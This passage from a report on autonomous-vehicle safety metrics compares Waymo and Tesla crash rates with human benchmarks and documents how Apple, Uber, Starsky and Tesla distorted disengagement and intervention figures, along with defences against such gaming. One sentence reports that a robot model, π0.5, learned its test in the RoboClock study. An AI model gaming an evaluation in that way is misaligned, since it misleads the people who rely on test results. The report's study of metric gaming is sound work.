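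The latest data show the same pattern by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against a human benchmark of 404, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against a benchmark of 169. Front-to-rear crashes are now nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. Waymo's rate of these crashes is still about half the human rate, so the larger share doesn't mean that its cars are more prone to them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types at all reporting companies. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, but it can't show whether any company's vehicles crash less often.

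### What the mileage shows about deaths

*Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

Waymo doesn't list fatal crashes separately. It says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its serious-injury category includes deaths, so at most three crashes were fatal. If none were, that would be strong evidence of a lower death rate than humans have, because a fleet with the human rate would have only a 0.2% chance of no fatal crashes. If all three were, the evidence would be weaker, because a fleet with the human rate would have a 15% chance of three or fewer. Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles that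 Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths, but their figure assumes no deaths.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These results are a reason to expect fewer deaths, but they depend on the simulator's accuracy.

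### An outside check

Teoh and colleagues also compared Waymo with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Because reporting thresholds differed, they read the description of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its sides. At least two of the three reviewers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

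Of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes, 64 met or may have met this standard. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval: 60% to 75%). If Teoh and colleagues had counted all 372 crashes, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4, or 83% higher than the human rate.

The result therefore depends on their judgement, but they would have had to misjudge 139 of the 308 crashes they rejected to bring the total to about 203, the number that would match the human rate. Across all companies, the federal reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes they coded as reportable and 16% of those they coded as not reportable. Many of the rejected crashes were probably very minor. In Waymo's latest data, 41% of reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

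Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but the Austin figure is based on two crashes.

### Which human drivers to compare with

Waymo and IIHS disagree most about how often people crash in San Francisco. These are their injury-crash benchmarks for human drivers, without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

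| City | Waymo's benchmark, per million miles | IIHS benchmark, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The two benchmarks agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high as the IIHS's. The periods differ slightly, but the gap is probably mainly because IIHS used the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 85% below its own benchmark and 47% below the IIHS benchmark. Waymo's weighting seems fairer, because driving through a crowded city centre is harder than driving through a suburb. But it changes the result so much that outsiders should check it, and Waymo publishes the mileage data they would need.

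Neither benchmark fully matches Waymo's driving conditions. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Waymo also can't adjust for time of day, because the public traffic data are annual averages. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Fortune (2026), argues that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human one. That is true of individual trips, but a mismatch in hours or speeds would have to be very large to produce an 82% difference in injury crashes.

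Another objection is that the average human driver is too weak a benchmark, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. In an insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo, Waymo's vehicles had 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than the overall human benchmark, and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the gap. No comparable crash rate exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

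The definition of a crash can matter even more than the choice of drivers.

| Human crash rate | Miles per crash |
|---|---|
| All crashes, ride-hail drivers in San Francisco | 15,414 |
| Police-reported, IIHS study areas, counted per vehicle | 246,000 |
| Police-reported, whole US, counted per vehicle | 304,000 |
| Police-reported, whole US, counted per crash | 540,000 |

Chen and Shladover criticize the ride-hail estimate because some of its assumptions make human drivers look worse than they are. Still, much of the 35-fold range comes from counting minor bumps. The last two rows use the same crashes.

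### Tesla's three kinds of miles

Tesla's crashes come from three kinds of driving: customers using Full Self-Driving while they watch the road, robotaxis carrying an employee as a safety monitor, and robotaxis that have carried no monitor since 22 January 2026.

Cars supervised by customers, by monitors or by nobody would crash at different rates even if their software were identical. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, and each uncorrected mistake causes a crash. If customers catch 99% of the mistakes, their cars crash once every million miles. If monitors catch 90%, their cars crash once every 100,000 miles. Unsupervised cars crash once every 10,000 miles. The real percentages are unknown, and Electrek points out that there are no data on how often Tesla's monitors prevent crashes. Waymo's simulations of its own takeovers suggest that supervision can have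 a large effect.

Fortune (2026) reported 14 robotaxi crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles up to mid-January, when the cars still had monitors, or about one every 57,000 miles. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reported 24 crashes of cars without monitors in nearly 2 million miles up to September, or about one every 83,000 miles.

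The cars seem to have crashed less often after the monitors left, but this is weak evidence of improvement. The 95% intervals overlap, at 34,000 to 105,000 miles per crash with monitors and 56,000 to 130,000 without, so chance could explain the difference. Tesla may also have removed monitors first where the driving was easiest.

The mileage is uncertain too. Electrek put Tesla's total without monitors at only 380,000 miles in late July. If both totals are right, the cars drove about four times as far in the next two months as in the previous six, and the distance per crash rose from about 42,000 miles to 108,000. Motorhead concludes instead that the cars became less safe, citing a surge from 3 crashes a month to 9 in August and 6 in September. One of the mileage figures may be wrong.

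Comparing Tesla's robotaxis with human drivers is no easier. EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) compares Tesla's rate with one police-reported human crash every 500,000 miles, which makes the robotaxis look about nine times worse. The 500,000-mile figure is close to the per-crash rate in the last row of the table, but a single fleet should be compared with the rate that counts each vehicle in a crash, which cuts the ratio to about five. That ratio is still too high, because Tesla has to report some crashes that a human driver wouldn't report to the police.

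Injury crashes avoid most of that problem but are rare. Motorhead mentions one injury crash without a monitor. Over 2 million miles, people would have 6.5 injury crashes at the rate in Waymo's benchmark for Austin and 2.8 at the rate in the IIHS benchmark. The chance of one or none would be about 1% at Waymo's rate and 22% at the IIHS rate. If Tesla's cars had only that one injury crash in 2 million miles, they would look significantly safer than people on Waymo's benchmark but not on the IIHS benchmark.

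A person may be driving a car remotely even when there is no monitor inside. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (O'Kane, 2026) describes two low-speed crashes in Austin in which someone was driving the car remotely while a monitor sat behind the wheel. By November, Motorhead had counted five crashes under remote driving, three of them since Tesla began removing monitors. Tesla's reports listed the automated system as engaged in all five. Because a person was driving, these crashes are poor evidence about the software, though they belong in the fleet's safety record.

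### Supervised driving

Tesla claims seven times fewer major collisions with Full Self-Driving than the US average. Koopman dismisses this figure as marketing in *New Tesla FSD safety data*. Tesla's own data suggest that much of the advantage does not come from the system. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives one major collision per 660,000 miles for US drivers overall, and one per 2.2 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic braking. Those Teslas therefore already have 3.3 times fewer major collisions per mile than average. That leaves a factor of about two for Full Self-Driving, some of which may come from owners choosing to use it on easier roads.

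A letter to NHTSA from two senators, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), lists more problems:

- Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with national tow-away crashes, a broader category that includes many milder ones.
- It counted a crash only if the system was on within 5 seconds of impact, while the federal limit is 30. A driver who took over 6 seconds before a crash would be left out.
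- Its automatic reports can miss a crash that destroys the car's communications equipment.

Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions could skew the US average in either direction, but says the improvement is too large for them to explain. However, the tow-away comparison and the shorter window both favour Tesla, so they are unlikely to cancel out.

Motorhead counted 950 crashes in federal reports in which airbags deployed and Tesla's driver assistance was involved from January to September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. Use of the system has grown quickly, and the share of miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42%, so the count alone doesn't show that the software got worse. Even a reliable crash rate would measure the car and an attentive driver together.

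### Fault and empty seats

Waymo's figures include crashes that its cars did nothing to cause. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly in another 5. Counting only those 10 would be unfair unless the human benchmark also left out crashes that the human driver didn't cause. It would also leave out crashes that a Waymo car provoked by stopping oddly. Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars, which suggests that odd braking isn't a large problem. But that estimate is based on only 13 crashes, and its uncertainty interval just includes no difference.

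Liability claims give a partial check on fault, because other people file them for harm they blame on the car. In the Swiss Re study, property damage claims fell by 88%, slightly less than injury claims did.

Empty cars complicate the comparison with human drivers. A private car always has a driver who can get hurt, but 31 of Waymo's 64 cars in the IIHS study had nobody inside. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. If half of all Waymo's miles were empty, dividing all its injury crashes by only the occupied miles would double the rate to 1.34 per million, still 64% below the benchmark. Waymo also notes that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell just as much as injury crashes.

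### New reporting rules and old software

On 16 June 2025 NHTSA raised its threshold for reporting crashes without injuries. According to Waymo (2025), companies must now report these crashes if the damage exceeds $1,000. Below that, they report only single-vehicle crashes and those where their car struck something. No database of human drivers' crashes uses this combination of criteria, so Waymo stopped comparing its total crash rate with human drivers'. It expects no effect on its figures for crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, because companies must still report all of them.

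The change makes simple comparisons between companies unreliable. In late 2025 Electrek compared Tesla's one crash per 62,500 miles with Waymo's one per 98,600. Tesla's robotaxi service began after the change. Waymo's 1,267 crashes included several years of minor scrapes that it would no longer have to report, so the true gap between their crash rates was probably wider.

Pooling several years of data makes Waymo's current cars look worse than they are on airbag crashes per mile, because many of the miles were driven by software the company no longer uses. Waymo's page gives an earlier total of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. The latest figures imply about 80 in 271.3 million, which leaves about 46 in the most recent 200 million. The rate fell from 0.48 per million miles to 0.23, too large a drop to attribute to chance.

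But a bad update would show up slowly in a pooled average. Waymo (2026) had covered about 220 million miles by the end of March, so the next quarter added roughly 51 million. If the rate of injury crashes had doubled in that quarter, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%. Quarterly figures would show the change much sooner, though with wider intervals.

### Harm without a collision

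The Austin robotaxi that passed a stopped school bus hit nobody, so the trip added miles but no crashes to Waymo's record. A car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything also adds no crash. The senators asked NHTSA to collect reports of such events, along with traffic violations and sudden stops.

Waymo says its figures include cases where another vehicle hits a robotaxi that has stopped in the road. They exclude crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police data also leave out untouched vehicles. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist, the crash is left out of the comparison, even if Waymo reports it to NHTSA.

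The main comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it has still driven too few miles. The comparison therefore can't show whether California was right to bar the cars from freeways in November.

### How far a company could shape the number

A company can't easily hide a serious injury. The injured person may call the police, go to hospital or make an insurance claim, and each of these leaves a record outside the company's control. Waymo classifies serious injuries from police reports that it obtains through public records requests, so other researchers can request the same reports. NHTSA can also investigate a company that fails to report a crash.

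Companies can more easily influence the details in a crash report. According to EVXL, Tesla added minor injuries and a hospitalization to a July 2025 robotaxi crash report five months later. Any injury rate calculated from the reports in the meantime would have been wrong. EVXL also reported that Tesla had redacted every crash description as confidential at the time of the change. Tesla has since released some of the descriptions.

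A company's reported mileage, the denominator of its crash rate, gets less outside scrutiny than its crashes. But to make a fleet with the human injury rate look 82% safer than human drivers, a company would have to report 5.6 times its true mileage. California's regulators collect mileage and ride data that would probably expose an error of that size. A company could more plausibly make its crash rate look better by adding easy miles, and adjusting for location alone would only partly correct for that.

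Companies also choose which outcomes to display. In 2025 Waymo removed police-reported crashes from its main page, saying that California's police records miss many minor crashes. The reason is sound, and the data remained available to download. But the change also removed one of the less flattering comparisons. In the 2024 paper, Waymo's crash rate was 55% lower than human drivers' for police-reported crashes and 80% lower for crashes with injuries.

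## Documented cases of distorted metrics

Companies can do little to disguise a serious injury, but they have much more freedom in how they count disengagements and interventions. The evidence on how they have used that freedom ranges from Apple's own filing with the California DMV to allegations by anonymous Uber staff.

### Apple's "important" disengagements

Apple changed its counting method partway through the period covered by its first disengagement report to California. Until June 2018 it counted manual takeovers (40,198) and disengagements by the software (36,359), according to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019). From July it counted only what it called "important disengagements".

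| | April 2017 to June 2018 | July to November 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles in automated mode | 24,604 | 56,135 |
| Disengagements counted | 76,557 | 28 |
| Miles per disengagement | 0.32 | 2,005 |

Apple's distance per disengagement rose about 6,200-fold. At the old rate, Apple would have had about 175,000 disengagements in the second period. The new definition almost certainly explains most of the change, but outsiders can't calculate how much, because Apple didn't publish both counts for the same miles.

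Apple told the DMV how it had narrowed its count of disengagements. *Self-Driving Test Miles Zoom In California* (Bigelow, 2019) quotes the filing, which defines an important disengagement as one that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. Apple had a reasonable case for this. It told safety drivers to take over at every construction zone and for every emergency vehicle, and section 227.50 didn't require companies to report takeovers that weren't needed for safety. But the rule did require them to report failures of the technology, whether or not they were dangerous. Apple's software gave up control when it couldn't track an object well enough or plan a path, and at least some of those cases look like failures.

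Apple's later reports suggest that it changed its threshold or its testing again. Fortune (2021) reported one disengagement every 118 miles in 2019 and every 145 miles in 2020. If Apple had kept its 2018 threshold and similar routes, its cars would have disengaged 17 times as often in 2019 as in 2018. Fortune took the rise from 118 to 145 as a sign of better technology, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time if the cars were equally reliable in both years.

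Cruise also relied on the rule's wording to leave an event out of its report. One of its cars had run a red light in San Francisco after the safety driver took over to avoid blocking a crosswalk. In Cruise's view, the driver hadn't acted for safety and the system hadn't failed, according to Hawkins in *California’s self-driving car reports are imperfect, but they’re better than nothing*.

Campaigners still compare companies by miles per disengagement. In March 2026, Consumer Watchdog (2026) contrasted Waymo's figure of nearly 20,000 with Nuro's of under 700, and concluded that Nuro's cars couldn't drive 700 miles without human intervention. This conclusion treats an average as a maximum. Under the Poisson model, a car that averages 700 miles between disengagements has a 37% chance of driving farther than that without one.

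### Uber's internal targets

Arizona didn't require disengagement reports, but Uber tracked similar events internally when it tested there. IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* describes three measures: miles per intervention, miles per critical intervention, and miles per "bad experience", such as harsh braking. CityLab (2018) reports that in one week of March 2017, the cars averaged 0.67 miles between interventions on a loop in Tempe, and 2 miles between bad experiences.

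A year later, Uber was struggling to meet its target of 13 miles per intervention, according to a 12News report that cited the New York Times. Press accounts compared this with Waymo's 5,600 miles in California. Waymo's cars were probably much better, but its figure used California's narrower definition, and Apple's filing shows that the choice of definition can change the figure greatly.

The allegations about ride smoothness come from Business Insider, which spoke to seven current and former employees and saw internal emails. In November 2017, a product document set a limit of one bad experience per ride for a year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard by itself. They cited safety, saying a sudden manoeuvre could endanger other drivers who weren't paying attention. An employee pointed out that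 gentler responses might also make the ride smoother.

The timing suggests a link but doesn't show that the smoothness target caused the decision. Business Insider also reported that some staff earned bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, and that Uber later admitted in a safety report that some of its progress measures had created "perverse incentives". Uber replied that only a few people had received milestone bonuses and that it had ended the practice.

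### What the NTSB found

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it lists include Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of safety drivers and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributes to an inadequate safety culture. It also cites Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The statement of cause doesn't mention a target for interventions or smoothness.

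The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other", and discarded her previous positions each time, so it never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected an imminent collision, but Uber had programmed it to suppress hard braking for one second in such cases. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms. After that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber hadn't designed the software to brake hard just to soften an impact.

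Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Uber's safety driver spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react. Uber had switched from two people in each car to one the previous autumn, despite safety concerns among staff, according to a New York Times report cited by Fortune (2018). Uber said the change let it run more cars and that a new tablet had simplified the second person's work. Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an Uber manager, had warned colleagues that safety drivers needed better training, according to The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019). Miller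 also said Uber could have cut its test fleet by up to 85% and still collected the safety data it needed, Smart Cities Dive reports.

There is no evidence that the driver was protecting Uber's intervention figure. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists professionalism, collaboration and initiative as the criteria for operators' bonuses, and miles are not among them. A driver who is watching a video also isn't choosing to let the car continue, because she hasn't seen the problem.

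Uber's suppression of emergency braking shows how a smoothness measure can mislead. Whatever Uber's reason, it would reduce the number of harsh-braking events while making the car more dangerous if the safety driver wasn't watching.

### A safety driver who held back

Starsky Robotics, which developed self-driving trucks, described on HackerNoon a clearer case of its staff improving a number. The company displayed miles per disengagement on a status board, and management told staff that investors cared about it. The figure improved for several weeks, but then the chief technology officer rode in the truck and found that it still had problems. The safety driver had started disengaging only when the truck threatened other traffic, believing that this helped the company.

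Unlike the staff in the hospital example, the driver had not been told to wait. The account gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement was false. But Starsky had little to gain from inventing a story that embarrassed it.

### Moving the human

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin began in June 2025 with employees in the passenger seat, and their role was unclear, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*. That September, Tesla moved them to the driver's seat, Gizmodo reported. A count of cars with an empty driver's seat would have dropped sharply, even if the software had stayed the same or improved.

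In January 2026 Elon Musk announced rides with no monitor in the car. A video from the same day shows two robotaxis followed closely by black Teslas. Electrek (2026) concluded that Tesla had moved the monitors into the following cars. The Drive (2026) pointed out that Musk's claim was literally true, since there was no monitor inside the robotaxi.

The video shows other cars following these two robotaxis, but not who was in those cars, whether those people could stop a robotaxi, or how many other trips had an escort. A following car may also be a sensible precaution. *Notes on Uber's "Please take us back" safety plan* suggests using one to test cargo vehicles that have no room for a safety driver. The problem is counting the miles as unsupervised. If people in the following cars could intervene, some of the miles in Tesla's crash rate for driving without monitors belong in a separate category.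 According to a retailer's blog post, Basenor's *Tesla Austin Robotaxi Fleet Goes Fully Unsupervised at One Year* (2026), the whole Austin fleet was running without monitors by June 2026, but that doesn't show whether other cars were following.

Robot demonstrations often leave out the human operator. Humanoids that boxed and danced at the IFA electronics fair in Berlin in September 2026 drew huge audiences online, but people with handheld controllers were operating almost all of them, according to Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de IFA 2026 impresionan* (2026). Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten videos from robot makers. Three were labelled as autonomous, one was partly labelled, five had no label, and the site couldn't check the last. Neither a label nor its absence proves whether somebody was steering, but a viewer who sees no helper will probably assume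 there were no interventions.

### Five ways to improve the number

These cases and the earlier examples suggest five ways to improve a number without improving the machine:

- **Redefine the event**, as Apple did.
- **Raise the helper's threshold** for stepping in, as Starsky's safety driver did.
- **Choose easier exposure.** Fenwick (2020), a law firm's critique, reports that some in the industry accused competitors of making their test miles easier over time, but it doesn't name them.
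- **Move the human out of the count**, into another vehicle, a remote centre or a job that nobody logs.
- **Stop the run early**, or publish only the runs that went well.

None of the cases here documents the last of these, but its effect is easy to calculate. If staff end a session whenever the hospital robot starts to struggle, and this removes half of its interventions from the log, its MTBI rises from 2 hours to almost 4. Selecting which runs to show can also exaggerate how long the robot works unsupervised. It has an 8% chance of working for five hours without help, but a company that tries 12 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one such run.

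The measures differ in how exposed they are. These ratings are rough judgements.

| Measure | Redefine the event | Raise the threshold | Easier exposure | Move the human | Stop early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagements per mile | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Interventions per hour, MTBI, neglect tolerance | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Remote requests per trip | Open | Open, in the software | Open | Open | Partly open |
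| Hard braking per mile | Mostly closed | Open, in the software | Open | Open | Partly open |
| Human-time horizon | Partly open | Closed if nobody may help | Open | Open for robots | Partly open |
| Injury crashes per mile | Mostly closed | Backfires | Open | Open | Mostly closed |

Software sets the thresholds for remote requests and hard braking, so engineers can change them for the whole fleet at once. A robot's time horizon can include hidden human work, such as resetting the scene or doing the gripping. Waiting longer to step in causes more crashes, so it worsens a crash-based metric. But a hidden helper can still prevent crashes in miles that the company calls unsupervised.

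### Defences and their costs

Defining events by sensor readings, as California's hard-braking rule does, is inexpensive and prevents most arguments about what counts as an event, but a company can still change the behaviour that the sensor measures. Uber could have recorded every harsh-braking event and still reduced the count by suppressing emergency braking.

The remedy is a second measure that gets worse when somebody games the first. A company could pair hard braking with a count of close approaches to other road users, which would rise if engineers reduced hard braking by making the software brake too gently. The company could improve both measures by driving very slowly, so it also needs a measure of speed or completed trips. Tommoro's robot trials paired MTBI with tasks per hour for a similar reason. Uber already had several measures, but they weren't enough, because weaker braking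 would have raised the intervention rate only if the safety driver was alert enough to intervene more often.

Audits have the best supporting evidence, though it is thin. A single ride by Starsky's technology officer exposed a number that had been misleading the company for weeks. At Uber, checks of in-car video between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone policy. Nine lost their jobs and the others had remedial training. But supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked those of the driver in the Tempe crash.

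More checking would have been practical. The Tempe centre had 254 safety drivers. If each drove 40 hours a week, watching a random 1% of the video would have taken about 100 hours a week, or the work of two or three people. That would have covered 24 minutes of each driver's week, probably enough to catch someone who spent a third of a trip looking at a phone.

After the crash, Uber stopped road tests for nine months, then resumed on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour, with two people in each car and a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also stopped suppressing emergency braking and reported no increase in false alarms at that speed. Its internal review recommended changing its performance evaluations of safety drivers to reward safety. The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the camera began to address the oversight failures,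 but it gave no figures for how much they reduced missed takeovers.

A fixed exposure mix keeps a move to easier work from inflating the MTBI. Moving 30 hours of the hospital robot's work from day to night nearly doubled its MTBI. If the hospital gave day and night equal weight whatever the schedule, the MTBI would stay at 2 hours. The estimate would be less precise, because the daytime rate would then come from 18 interventions instead of 45. Outsiders also need the exposure data. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, a proposal from San Francisco's county transportation authority, criticizes the lack of public data on even the total automated miles that each company drives in a given area.

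Using the same route for every test is a cruder version of this defence. Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times along the route where Herzberg died. This repetition made the route useful for comparing software versions, but didn't reveal how the software would handle a person crossing with a bicycle.

*RoboClock* used unseen tasks to show that π0.5 had learned its test. The best protection against this problem is for outsiders to run trials at unfamiliar sites, although such trials are slow and expensive with real robots. The outsiders also need to control when each run starts and stops, because otherwise the developer can still publish only the results from its best day.

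### Keeping the number inside the company

Developers can reply that even a flawed measure is useful to people who know how it was produced. Starsky says on HackerNoon that it might still use miles per disengagement to compare software versions under similar conditions. Its engineers know which disengagements were planned, which route the truck took and what they were trying to learn. They can also examine each disengagement. For many purposes they prefer a direct measure, such as how well the truck stays in the centre of its lane.

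After the crash, Uber similarly said in a statement quoted in *Uber Metrics for Autonomous Vehicle Performance* that miles per intervention was one of many measures it used to track its system's improvement, not a measure of overall safety. Uber added that the same software could get very different results depending on where and how the company tested it.

The reply is sound on engineering grounds, but keeping a number private doesn't prevent gaming. Starsky's status board was internal, and the driver still distorted the figure because management had linked it to investors. A company that wants an accurate internal number should avoid using it to judge safety drivers or impress investors, and should expect it to get worse sometimes. When Starsky moved its trucks to a harder highway, its engineers could learn more from a week with more disengagements than from a week with none.
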